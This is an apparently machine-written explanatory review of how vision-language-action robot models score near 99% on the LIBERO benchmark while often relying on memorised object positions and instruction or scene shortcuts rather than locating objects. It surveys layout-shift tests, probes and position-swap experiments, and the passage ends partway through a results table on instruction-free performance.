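# Fixed benchmarks and spatial understanding in vision-language-action robot models

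## What do fixed robot benchmarks measure?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot. Most start as vision-language models, which have learned from large collections of pictures and text to describe images and answer questions about them. They then learn to output movements by training on recordings of robots at work. On the field's most widely used benchmark, the best VLA models now complete about 99% of attempts. Yet several research groups have found that such models often fail when an object is not where it was in training. Both findings can be true because of what the benchmark requires of the robot.

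### Learning from demonstrations

A typical VLA model has two parts. A vision-language backbone turns the images and the instruction into internal features, and an action head turns those features into motor commands. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which describes an open-source robot system, most backbones have 2 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the full range is 500 million to 7 billion.

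The inputs vary somewhat. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA, an early open model, as taking the instruction and a single image from a fixed camera. In *NF-VLA*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give their model the instruction, two images and the robot's readings of its own posture. The output is more uniform. It consists of seven numbers for each time step, three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. OpenVLA produces one such set at a time. Newer models produce an action chunk, which is a short run of consecutive steps. Deng and colleagues use chunks of ten steps. The robot can carry out part of a chunk and then get fresh images from the cameras. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a model called π0.5 with ten-step chunks and executed only the first five steps of each.

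All these models learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task while software records a demonstration, which consists of the images and the commands sent to the arm. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that, given the images and the task instruction from one moment of a demonstration, it outputs what the person did next. The result is a policy, a trained rule that chooses the robot's next movements from what the robot observes.

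How the network represents a movement differs from model to model. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains the scheme in OpenVLA: each of the seven numbers falls into one of 256 equal bins, which span the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training values, and the network predicts the bin just as a language model predicts the next word. Many later models keep the numbers continuous and use flow matching instead. The network starts from random noise in the shape of a chunk and refines it in small steps,

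A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v,

where A is the chunk, τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), δ is the step size and v is the direction of change that the network predicts from the current chunk, the images and the instruction. Under both schemes, training rewards agreement with the recorded movement. It contains no check on why that movement was the right one.

The same few models recur in research on these failures. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). Physical Intelligence built π0, which joins a vision-language model to a flow-matching action head, and its successor π0.5, which was trained on more varied data. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) lists π0 at 3.3 billion parameters, π0.5 at 3.6 billion, and SmolVLA, a deliberately compact model, at 0.45 billion. NVIDIA develops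 the GR00T series, which includes GR00T-N1.6 and the later GR00T-N1.7, with humanoid robots in mind. According to *Being-H0.5* (BeingBeyond Team, 2026), the model of that name had the most varied training data of any model when it appeared in January 2026: 16,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view, 14,000 hours of robot manipulation across 30 kinds of robot, and the equivalent of 5,000 hours of general image-and-text data.

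### LIBERO and its scores

Researchers test a policy in episodes. Each episode starts with the arm and the objects in a given state and ends when the task is complete or time runs out. The success rate is the share of episodes that end with the task complete. It estimates a probability that *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines as the chance that the scene passes a yes-or-no goal test G at some step t before a limit H. For the ketchup task, G would check whether the ketchup is in the basket. The success rate gives no partial credit and doesn't record how the arm attempted the task. An arm that heads for the wrong bottle and an arm that finds the right bottle but drops it both score zero.

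LIBERO (2023) is a benchmark of 130 simulated household tasks for the Franka Panda, a common research arm. VLA studies normally use 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff* (2026) gives the usual account of what each suite is meant to isolate: the arrangement of objects in Spatial, their identity in Object, the aim of the task in Goal, and longer sequences in Long.

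In the Object suite, every task is to pick up one grocery item, such as ketchup, butter or milk, and put it in a basket. In the Spatial suite, every task is to put a black bowl on a plate, and each instruction describes the bowl by its location, such as "next to the ramekin" or "from table center". The Goal suite includes tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove or turning the stove on, and each Long task combines two such jobs.

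For each task, LIBERO provides 50 human demonstrations for training and 50 start states for testing. Deng and colleagues follow the current protocol by running each start state once, for 500 episodes per suite and 2,000 in total.

The suite names suggest that a policy has to cope with new arrangements, new objects or new goals. It does not, because the 40 test tasks are the 40 training tasks. Zhou and colleagues set this out in a notation that is useful for everything that follows. A task is a triple,

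T = (l, e, G),

with l the instruction, e the environment and G the goal test. The environment in turn has three components, e = (W, O, R₀): the visual setting W, the set of objects O, and the layout R₀, meaning where everything stands at the start. If a prime marks the test version of a task, then in LIBERO

l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G,

and R₀′ differs from R₀ only slightly. The ketchup task at test time has the same sentence, the same table, the same groceries and the same basket as in the demonstrations. Only the exact positions vary.

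Emukpere and colleagues report that LIBERO places objects within predefined regions 2 to 5 cm wide. Zhou and colleagues call this variation visually imperceptible, which is a bit strong, since a person would notice a 5 cm shift. The regions are still small compared with a table. A 5 cm square covers about one seventieth of the 35 by 50 cm workspace that Emukpere and colleagues use in their own experiments. Meta-World, another common benchmark for robot arms, is looser, with regions from 0 to 20 cm wide depending on the task.

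Machine-learning researchers call this in-distribution testing, in which the test cases come from the same range of situations as the training data. It is a legitimate and ordinary way to check that a system has learned what its trainers tried to teach, and a robot that cannot put away the groceries it practised on is unlikely to manage others. Much of LIBERO's design also reflects its original purpose, which was to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and carries over some of what it learned to later tasks. For that question it makes sense to test the robot on tasks it has practised. VLA researchers use the same tasks but don't train on them in sequence, so the problem is less LIBERO itself than treating its score as a measure of general ability.

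In 2024 the score still separated good policies from poor ones. *Beyond Which* (2026), which introduces the model W³H-VLA, collects results from several years, and Emukpere and colleagues give a second set from LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library. All figures below are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
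| OpenVLA | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 76.5 | *Beyond Which* |
| SmolVLA | 90 | 96 | 92 | 71 | 87.3 | Emukpere and colleagues |
| π0 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 | *Beyond Which* |
| π0, LeRobot version | 90 | 86 | 95 | 73 | 86.0 | Emukpere and colleagues |
| π0.5, LeRobot version | 97 | 99 | 98 | 96 | 97.5 | Emukpere and colleagues |
| W³H-VLA | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.9 | *Beyond Which* |

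OpenVLA failed nearly half of the Long episodes. By 2026, reported success rates on LIBERO were close to 100%. Deng and colleagues cite 96.85% for π0.5 and report 98.35% for their own model, and the BeingBeyond Team report 98.9% for Being-H0.5 when fine-tuned for LIBERO alone. *ThinkWAM* (2026) reports 1,974 successes in 2,000 episodes, with a perfect score on all ten Object tasks, which leaves no room for a better policy to score higher on that suite.

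The ranking among scores this high means very little. If the 2,000 episodes are independent, a score near 98.5% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The difference between 98.35% and 98.9% is 11 episodes, which chance could easily produce. Training and software affect scores more than that. The two π0 rows in the table differ by 8 points, although scores for π0.5 are more consistent. Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 themselves and got 96.7%, close to the other published values.

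The model from Deng and colleagues started from a vision-language model of 500 million parameters and had no robot training before LIBERO, yet it scored higher than the published figure for π0.5, which had a great deal of robot training. The demonstrations that come with LIBERO are therefore enough to reach a top score on it, and a model's LIBERO average is a poor measure of what it gains from thousands of hours of data from other robots.

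### What spatial understanding would require

Out-of-distribution testing puts a policy in situations outside the range of its training data. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven things in the LIBERO scenes: the layout, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the images. A policy that fails because the image is blurred may have no trouble with spatial understanding. A layout shift, which changes object positions and holds everything else constant, is a more telling test of that ability. The objects and regions in a layout shift can still be familiar. Emukpere and colleagues withhold some pairings of object and region from training, so that only the combination is new at test time.

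For such tests to measure spatial understanding, the term needs a definition that an observer can check. One workable definition is that the robot's action changes correctly when the object named in the instruction moves or the named relation changes, and stays the same when irrelevant things change. In the notation above, if the instruction l stays fixed but R₀ changes so that the ketchup stands 20 cm further left, the gripper should go 20 cm further left. If the scene stays fixed and l changes from ketchup to milk, the gripper should go to the milk. If only the tablecloth changes, the gripper should go where it went before.

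Spatial relations need separate treatment because the correct object can change even when none of the candidates move. For example, a scene might have two identical black bowls with a ramekin beside the left one, and the instruction might be to pick up the bowl next to the ramekin. If the ramekin is then moved beside the right-hand bowl, that bowl becomes the correct one, but a policy that had only learned where the left bowl stands would still pick up the left bowl.

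Both halves of the definition are needed. A policy that makes the same movement whatever the cameras show would pass every test of whether it is unaffected by irrelevant changes. Fei and colleagues therefore separate layout changes that add distracting objects from those that move the target. "Stays the same" has to refer to the destination and the outcome rather than to each joint angle, since a new object in the way may require a detour.

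Visual grounding, in a practical sense, means finding the object or place that the instruction names in the current image and acting on it. It is easy to confuse with object recognition. A network may carry the information that a certain bottle is ketchup and still send the arm somewhere else, so success at naming things in pictures is not enough to show visual grounding.

Fixed benchmarks also measure motor skill. A robot may fail because it fumbles the grasp on the right bottle or because it picks up the wrong object. Emukpere and colleagues therefore record three measures, while LIBERO records one. "Success" means that the arm holds the requested object at the end of the episode, "grasp-anything" means that it grasped some object at some point, and "reach" means that the gripper finished within 5 cm of the requested object. Zhang and colleagues also report reach but define it by where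 the gripper first closes, so the two sets of reach figures are not interchangeable.

Moving the objects in a test also makes failures harder to interpret. If the ketchup is now in a corner of the table that the arm never reached in the demonstrations, the arm may fail because it has never practised the movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rules out this explanation through what it calls kinematic isolation, which means testing only with places and motions that occurred in training.

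When the layout is fixed, even better measures cannot distinguish a policy that locates an object from one that recalls its usual position. In their least varied condition, designed to resemble LIBERO, Emukpere and colleagues place each object within a region of 4 by 6 cm. No point in that region is more than 3.6 cm from its centre. A gripper that always went to the centre of the right region would therefore finish within 5 cm of the object every time and score 100% on reach, without any information about where in the region the object was. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the original LIBERO scenes, locating the named object and recalling its usual position lead to the same reach. A policy that does either would be expected to have a success rate of 99%.

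## How can a model pass without locating the object?

When the layout is fixed, neither training nor testing can distinguish a policy that locates the ketchup from one that has memorised its position. Both make the recorded movement, so they have the same training error. With the same layout, more demonstrations would not favour either policy, and more test episodes would not show which one training had produced.

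### Several rules fit the same demonstrations

The problem is older than VLA models. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Their simplest example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures with the same layout but does no better than chance when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it has learned to classify by location rather than shape. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all have separated the training pictures, so nothing in them showed that the researchers intended shape to be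 the rule.

The robot version is easy to write down. Let x be the position of the ketchup along one axis of the table, and let g be the destination that the policy outputs. If the person who recorded the demonstrations always went to the ketchup, the training error is roughly the average of (g − x)². A policy that locates the ketchup has g = x and an error of zero. A policy that stores the average position has an error equal to the variance of x. For positions spread evenly over a region of width w, that is

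error of recall = w² / 12.

The typical miss is the square root of this, about 0.6 cm for a 2 cm region and 1.4 cm for a 5 cm region. So the two rules are strictly equivalent only when the layout never changes. If the layout varies at all, the model can reduce its training error by using the image. In a narrow region the reduction is small, and with 50 demonstrations per task, normal variation in how people steer the robot may hide part of it.

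A policy can also follow an intermediate rule, going to the stored place and then adjusting to whatever object is there. In a narrow region, this rule can reduce the training error to zero. It uses the camera but doesn't check that the object is ketchup, so it would fail if the ketchup and the milk traded places.

A related problem in imitation learning is causal confusion, in which a policy comes to depend on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. De Haan and colleagues identified it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a common case, in which the policy largely repeats its previous action. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues report in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) that causally confused policies have low error on recorded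 data but perform poorly once they are in control.

A stored object position is harder to catch than that. Nothing the arm does on its way to the ketchup changes where the ketchup stood at the start, so the link between task and place still holds when the policy is in control, and the success rate stays high. Only a change to the layout breaks the link. (The stored place may depend on the words of the instruction or on the look of the scene, and the two cases need different tests.)

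### A blind grasp

Storing a position is enough only if the gripper can tolerate the remaining error. A one-dimensional example shows how much this depends on the width of the region. Its numbers are illustrative. Assume that the gripper opens to 8 cm and that the object is 5 cm wide. A gripper centred on the object has 1.5 cm to spare on each side, so a grasp succeeds if the error is at most 1.5 cm. The policy ignores its cameras and always closes the gripper at the centre of the region, while the object is equally likely to stand anywhere in it. Then

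P(success) = min(1, 2t / w),

where t is the tolerance of 1.5 cm and w is again the width of the region. The blind policy always succeeds in a 2 cm region. It succeeds in 60% of episodes in a 5 cm region and in 25% in a 12 cm region.

Policies on LIBERO receive images from a camera on the simulated arm's wrist and a fixed camera that views the whole scene, as *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes. The wrist camera gives a close view of whatever is under the gripper, which the policy needs for a last-moment adjustment. If that view lets the policy correct another 3 cm of error, t rises to 4.5 cm.

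| Width of region | Blind grasp | With 3 cm of correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 100% | 100% |
| 5 cm | 60% | 100% |
| 12 cm | 25% | 75% |

Such a policy would score perfectly in any region up to 9 cm wide, including LIBERO's 2 to 5 cm regions, while still taking its destination from memory.

It is less clear how much a real wrist camera adds. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) compares two versions of one model on the ten Long tasks, with 200 episodes for each version. Adding a wrist camera to the fixed camera raised the success rate from 10.5% to 40.0%, with an improvement on every task. The two-camera version failed all 200 episodes when a black image replaced the fixed camera's view, so the wrist view could not substitute for the wider one. Both versions score far below the usual level on this suite. The experiment also kept LIBERO's own start states, so it shows that the wrist view helps,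 but not how many centimetres of displacement it can compensate for.

### Where the LIBERO targets stand

The width of the region matters a great deal in the example, and Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, measured it from the files of start states that come with LIBERO. Their preprint defines the placement radius of an object as the radius of the smallest disc that contains all its start positions,

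R = min over c of ( max over s of ‖x(s) − c‖ ),

where s runs over the start states of a task, x(s) is the object's position on the table and c is any point on the table. A single stored point lies within a distance δ of every start position exactly when R is no larger than δ. Computing R takes no training and no simulation.

Each LIBERO task file also declares a region that the target's position is supposed to come from. Allada and colleagues compared these regions with the positions that actually occur. The figures are in centimetres, and the first two columns are averages over each suite's tasks except where the table gives a range.

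| Suite | Declared side | Actual spread | Mean placement radius of target (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.15 (1.49–4.49) |
| Goal | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.48 (0.00–2.48) |
| Long | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.10 (2.85–3.28) |
| Object | 5.0 | 0.0–1.9 | 0.30 (0.00–1.17) |

The Object suite differs from the others. In six of its ten tasks, the target stands at the same point in all 50 start states, to the limit of numerical precision. The ten targets share two places on the table, 22.1 cm apart, with five tasks at each, so a lookup table for the whole suite would need only two entries for the targets. Some lack of variation is understandable, since the tasks differ in which item the robot must fetch and not in where the item stands. But the task files declare placement areas of 5 by 5 cm, and the start states do not fill them. Allada and colleagues call this a defect in how the states were generated.

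To test whether this matters, they took one task, picking up the alphabet soup, and redrew the soup's position from the full declared square, leaving the rest of the start states unchanged. A hand-written controller did the picking and placing. In the lookup condition, it received only the average positions of the soup and the basket in the original files, with no image or instruction. It succeeded in 25 of 30 episodes (83%) on the original start states but only 10 of 30 on the redrawn ones, a drop that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0007). When the controller instead received the true positions at the start of each episode, it succeeded in all 30 redrawn states, so the new positions were evidently not too hard for it.

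Allada and colleagues also shifted the stored grasp point by fixed distances on two tasks, with ten episodes at each distance. On one task, successes fell from 10 with no shift to 9 at 1 cm, 5 at 2 cm and none at 4 cm. On the soup task, they fell from 6 to 5, 4 and none at the same distances. The real tolerance seems to be a centimetre or two, with no sharp cutoff like the one the example assumed. They reasonably don't give an exact figure, because ten episodes are few and the direction of the shift changed along with the start state.

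This audit shows that a shortcut exists, but not that any trained policy uses it. The intervention covers one task and one hand-written controller, and the redrawn states come from the preprint, not an official LIBERO release. The only learned component in the experiment, a network that predicts the goal position, fell from 19 to 13 successes out of 30. That difference could be chance (p = 0.18), or the network may do worse at unfamiliar positions. The defect cannot explain the high scores on LIBERO as a whole, because the best policies do nearly as well on Spatial, Goal and Long, where the targets move within their regions.

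In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on trained policies. They drew new start states from LIBERO's own generator and ran three policies for 10,000 episodes each. Every policy's success rate changed by less than one percentage point, with π0.5 going from 97.55% to 97.41%. How much this shows about the Object suite depends on whether the generator fills the declared squares or repeats the narrow spread of the original files. If it fills them, the policies cannot be doing a blind lookup of the kind that failed on the soup task. That controller lost 50 percentage points, and a similar loss across the Object suite, which supplies a quarter of the tasks, would have lowered the average by about 12 points. A policy that adjusts to whatever is at the stored place could still have performed just as well.

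### Passing without reading the instruction

Jiang and colleagues also asked how much of a VLA model is needed for a high LIBERO score. The question is somewhat urgent because, by their count, 79 preprints reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. They built a deliberately limited model, which they call a probe, from a pretrained image encoder and a small network that outputs movements. It has 90 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as π0.5, and was not pretrained on robot data. It also takes no text input. Each task, such as "ketchup" or "milk", is identified only by a number, and training attaches a list of adjustable values to each number.

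The probe scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. The first three scores are within one percentage point of the best published results. These are scores for the best of several saved versions of the probe, chosen on the test itself, which inflates the scores. The final version averages 95.1% instead of 97.6%, still far above OpenVLA's 76.5%. The same design reaches only 18.8% on RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks with much more varied scenes and objects, where the best published result is 79.2%. The probe's high scores therefore depend a lot on the LIBERO benchmark itself.

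The probe receives no language, but it still receives images from both cameras and readings of the arm's posture. It may well have learned what the ketchup looks like while learning task seven, for example. Its scores are therefore good evidence that LIBERO doesn't test whether a policy understands instructions, but much weaker evidence that a policy can pass without vision. They also don't show that any particular VLA model lacks understanding. Jiang and colleagues compare the benchmark to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answer key, so passing doesn't prove that someone can drive, though many who pass can drive well.

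*Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026) deliberately builds the recall into the policy. The policy's memory has one entry for every frame of the demonstrations, which pairs a compressed description of the images, the arm's posture and the instruction with the movement that followed. During a test, the policy compares the current moment with all the entries and averages the stored movements, giving the closest matches the most weight. A small network then corrects the average. The policy has 14 million parameters in total, uses one memory for all 40 tasks, and succeeds in 92.2% of LIBERO episodes.

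This policy does use the images, so it can respond to small differences in position, but its movements stay close to recorded ones. Wang reports that none of the correction networks worked beyond the area that the demonstrations covered. On the Goal suite, adding a term that favours entries with a matching instruction raised success from 8% to 94%. A policy can evidently need the instruction to select a stored movement without using it to find anything in the image. Some ordinary policies may also work this way. Wang cites earlier work by He and colleagues, who found that diffusion policies (which, like flow-matching models, refine random noise into a movement) largely reproduce their training sequences when the dataset is small, and reports experiments that support this.

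### Taking the target away

One way to test whether a trained VLA model is recalling a movement is to remove the evidence the movement should depend on. Zhou and colleagues did this with the LIBERO task "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". In one trial they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup but kept the instruction, and the arm went to the can and grasped it. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm still made a grasping motion where the bottle normally stands. Finally, they restored the scene and replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd", and the movement was almost the same as with the real instruction.

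These demonstrations are qualitative, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They show example episodes without counting how often each behaviour occurred. The tests also leave the robot with no correct movement to make. Training contained no episodes in which the arm stayed still because the item was missing or the command meaningless, so it is unclear what a policy that normally does locate objects would do in these cases. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* makes the same point about episodes with an absent target, arguing that the premise of the task no longer holds and that treating the failure as proof of a breakdown in reasoning is problematic. Jiang and colleagues object more broadly that LIBERO-PRO's altered inputs lie outside the training data, so a lower score may mean only that the policy generalises weakly.

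The removal test still shows what the policy does by default. If the arm reaches for an empty spot, the policy has stored that spot in connection with the words or the scene. The test doesn't show whether the arm would still go there if the dressing were visible elsewhere on the table. The nonsense test is also limited. If a scene occurred with only one instruction in training, the scene alone identifies the movement, so a policy could rely on it when the words are useless yet follow the words when they make sense.

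### What pretraining adds on LIBERO and CALVIN

The model from Deng and colleagues reached a top LIBERO score without robot pretraining, but it also differed from its rivals in other ways. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests the effect of pretraining more directly by comparing three versions of one model. One version was trained directly on the benchmark's demonstrations. Another was first trained on about 924,000 recorded robot episodes, and the third on those episodes plus about 14.6 million examples that pair text with images or video. For LIBERO, each version was then fine-tuned on the demonstrations from all four suites together.

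They repeated the comparison on CALVIN, where a simulated arm must carry out chains of five instructions at a table with coloured blocks. The score is the average number of tasks completed in a row. They used the version in which the policy trains in three environments and is tested in a fourth.

| Pretraining | LIBERO success rate | CALVIN average chain, out of 5 | CALVIN chains completed in full |
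|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 3.669 | 58.7% |
| Robot data | 96.25% | 3.860 | 62.7% |
| Robot and vision-language data | 97.2% | 4.086 | 71.1% |

On LIBERO, the version without pretraining scores highest of the three, but the margin is too small to be meaningful. On CALVIN, both pretrained versions score higher than the one without pretraining, and adding vision-language data helps more than robot data alone. The researchers conclude that memorised movements are enough for LIBERO and that relying on them "fails catastrophically" on CALVIN. The results support the first conclusion, but the second is too strong, since the version without pretraining still completes 90% as many CALVIN tasks as the best one. Part of this modest gap may also come from computing power, because the training with vision-language data ran on 24 processors and the training with robot data alone on 16.

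CALVIN is also a flawed test of locating objects. Jiang and colleagues point out that the blocks start in a range of positions during training but always in the same positions in the standard test. When they drew new test positions from the training range, the average number of tasks that the VLA model X-VLA completed in a row fell from 4.17 to 3.14, and two older policies lost 0.75 and 0.50 tasks. All three losses are larger than the 0.42-task gap between the best and worst pretraining recipes. Their probe, which cannot process text, scores 3.242 on the standard test.

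## How do words and scenes trigger memorised movements?

A policy that recalls stored movements needs a cue to select one. In LIBERO's training data, the instruction to pick up the ketchup and the ketchup scene always appeared with the same movement, so either can serve as the cue. A policy has an instruction shortcut if the words select the stored place or movement whatever the camera shows, and a scene shortcut if the familiar scene selects it whatever the words are. The ordinary test doesn't distinguish the two shortcuts because the instruction and scene always match, so several groups have built tests in which they conflict.

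### Four words in the coffee task

The simplest of these tests is "Preparing Morning Coffee", a task in BeTTER, a simulated benchmark that *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* introduces. There is a red object and a blue object, one at the top and one at the bottom. The instruction identifies the object to grasp either by its place ("top" or "bottom") or by its colour ("red" or "blue").

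In training, the red object was at the bottom, so "red" went with a downward movement. For the test, the researchers put the red object at the top and asked for "red" again. The paper describes the training set only briefly, but the researchers also seem to have tested the place words with an arrangement of colours not paired with them in training.

If the arm goes down for "red", kinematic isolation rules out the explanation that it never learned to go up. The arm had practised both movements, and both objects were familiar. Only the pairing of word and arrangement was new. The results below show how often, in per cent, each of three models grasped the correct object.

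| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" (now at the top) | "blue" (now at the bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| Random guess | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

GR00T-N1.6's 5% is more informative than 50% would have been. Take a policy that ignores the colour word and goes to the top object with probability q. It succeeds on "red" with probability q and on "blue" with probability 1 − q, so for any q,

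success on "red" + success on "blue" = 1.

The two colour scores add up to 1.40 for Being-H0.5, 1.05 for π0.5 and 0.10 for GR00T-N1.6. As long as the arm grasps one of the two objects, a sum as low as 0.10 is possible only if the word affects the choice and the choice is nearly always wrong. This would happen if GR00T-N1.6 still responded to "red" by moving down and to "blue" by moving up. The researchers call this a lexical-kinematic shortcut, in which a single word triggers a single learned motion.

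The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but all the rates in the table are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 trials per cell. On that assumption, GR00T-N1.6 succeeded once in 20 attempts on each colour. A fair coin tossed 20 times would land heads at most once in about 1 of every 50,000 such sets. The evidence on π0.5 is much weaker, because its scores would be between 7 and 14 out of 20, which coin tosses often produce. The researchers write that the scores "consistently deviate from random guessing", which isn't true of π0.5.

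They also describe GR00T-N1.6 as perfect on spatial instructions, but the top place was at the top in every arrangement. A policy that had tied "top" to moving up and "bottom" to moving down would score 100% on both words without using any visual input. The same shortcut can therefore produce both the 100% on place words and the 5% on colour words, because exchanging the objects changes the correct movement for a colour word but not for a place word.

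Being-H0.5, by contrast, seems mostly to go to the top object. It did well whenever the correct object was at the top and poorly when it was at the bottom. The words still had some effect, since it sometimes succeeded on "bottom" and "blue", where a policy that always went to the top would have scored zero.

π0.5 often stopped before reaching either object. The researchers suggest that the word "red" called for a downward movement while the image called for an upward one, and that the two roughly cancelled out until random noise tipped the balance. They didn't measure this. The halting also makes the 50% baseline less useful, because that baseline assumes that the arm always grasps something.

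Some of the contrast between the models may come from the fine-tuning. The researchers froze GR00T-N1.6's vision and language components because updating them on the small BeTTER dataset made the model forget much of what it had learned about meaning. Training could therefore change only the action head and the layers that connect it to the frozen components, so the link between "red" and moving down must have formed there. The researchers don't mention freezing these components in the other two models.

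### Order, progress and lookalikes

Other BeTTER tasks test for the same habit in the order of steps. In "Packing Fast Food Order", every training sequence began with the burger, followed by either the fries or the drink. The new instruction was to pack the fries and then the drink. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink (new) |
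|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75 | 40 | 15 |
| Being-H0.5 | 65 | 40 | 0 |

The policies tended to start with the burger anyway. The researchers call this behavioural inertia, and it looks like a scene shortcut, since in training the burger always came first when the tray was full. But this test rules out unfamiliar movements less completely than the coffee task does. In training, the arm always went for the fries after packing a burger and never from its starting pose, so the new order also required movements that the demonstrations didn't quite contain. The policies also failed about half of the practised sequences.

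In a variant of this task, training episodes began with two burgers on the table, and the robot's operator packed one of them before the fries. One remaining burger was a reliable sign that the first step was done. When an episode began with only one burger, the policies skipped the burger and went for the fries. The paper does not report how often this failure occurred.

BeTTER also replaces target objects with lookalikes. When a red block replaced the red apple in a lunch-packing task, the policies often grasped the block, although π0.5 correctly refused it in 85% of trials. When the task was to clear rubbish from an office desk with a new layout, all three models sometimes picked up other objects, such as a computer mouse. These errors are hard to attribute to either shortcut, because a policy that looks for something red and roughly apple-sized is using the image, but too coarsely.

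### Separating the two shortcuts

In the coffee task the arm has two possible destinations, so a wrong choice can have more than one explanation. Zhang and colleagues designed a pair of tests in which the arm would go to a different destination depending on which explanation is correct. They ran the tests on six models, using five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite.

The first test is the position swap from LIBERO-PRO, in which the requested object trades places with another object and the instruction stays the same. If the arm still goes to the requested object's old place, either the words or the scene could have triggered the movement, because both are linked to that place.

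The second test, Task-paired, keeps the scene but changes the request to another object already on the table. That object has its own training task, in which it stood in a different place, now occupied by another object. Each of the three explanations therefore predicts a different destination.

| Test | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Visual grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position swap | Requested object's old place | Requested object's old place | Requested object's new place |
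| New request, same scene | Place of the scene's original target | Place where the newly requested object stood in its own training task | Place where the newly requested object stands now |

Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed. This measures the choice of destination, not whether the grasp held. The percentages in the table are out of 100 episodes for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA, and out of 200 for the other models. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster successor to OpenVLA, TurboVLA is a small model built for speed, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs movements as a sequence of tokens.

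| Model | Swap: old place | Swap: moved object | New request: scene's original target | New request: requested object's training place | New request: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

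After a position swap, five of the six models went to the object's old position and never reached the moved object. These five responded differently to a new request. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the scene's original target every time, as if the instruction had not changed, and SmolVLA usually did. π0 and π0-FAST changed destination with the instruction but reached the wrong object, because they went to where the requested object had stood in training. A test that only measured whether behaviour changes with the words would have scored these two models well.

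π0.5 is a mixture. It mostly followed the instruction shortcut, sometimes followed the scene, and in the position swap reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter count of 28. LIBERO's Object suite uses only two target places, and in two of the five tasks the swap happened to put the requested object on the other one. An arm that arrived there might have been recalling a different task, so the stricter count leaves out those 14 episodes. (They also looked inside the model to find out whether π0.5 had located the object in the episodes where the arm went elsewhere, which is a separate question from what the arm did.)

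Each of the near-unanimous percentages comes from only five scenes, with 20 or 40 episodes per scene, and start states in the Object suite barely differ, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. The percentages firmly establish what these models do in those scenes. It is less certain how often the same models would follow each cue elsewhere, and there is evidence that the balance between cues can shift.

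### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, first tested how much of LIBERO three models could do with the usual images but no instructions. With instructions, all three models succeed in over 94% of episodes on average. The table shows their success rates without instructions, in per cent.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
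|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

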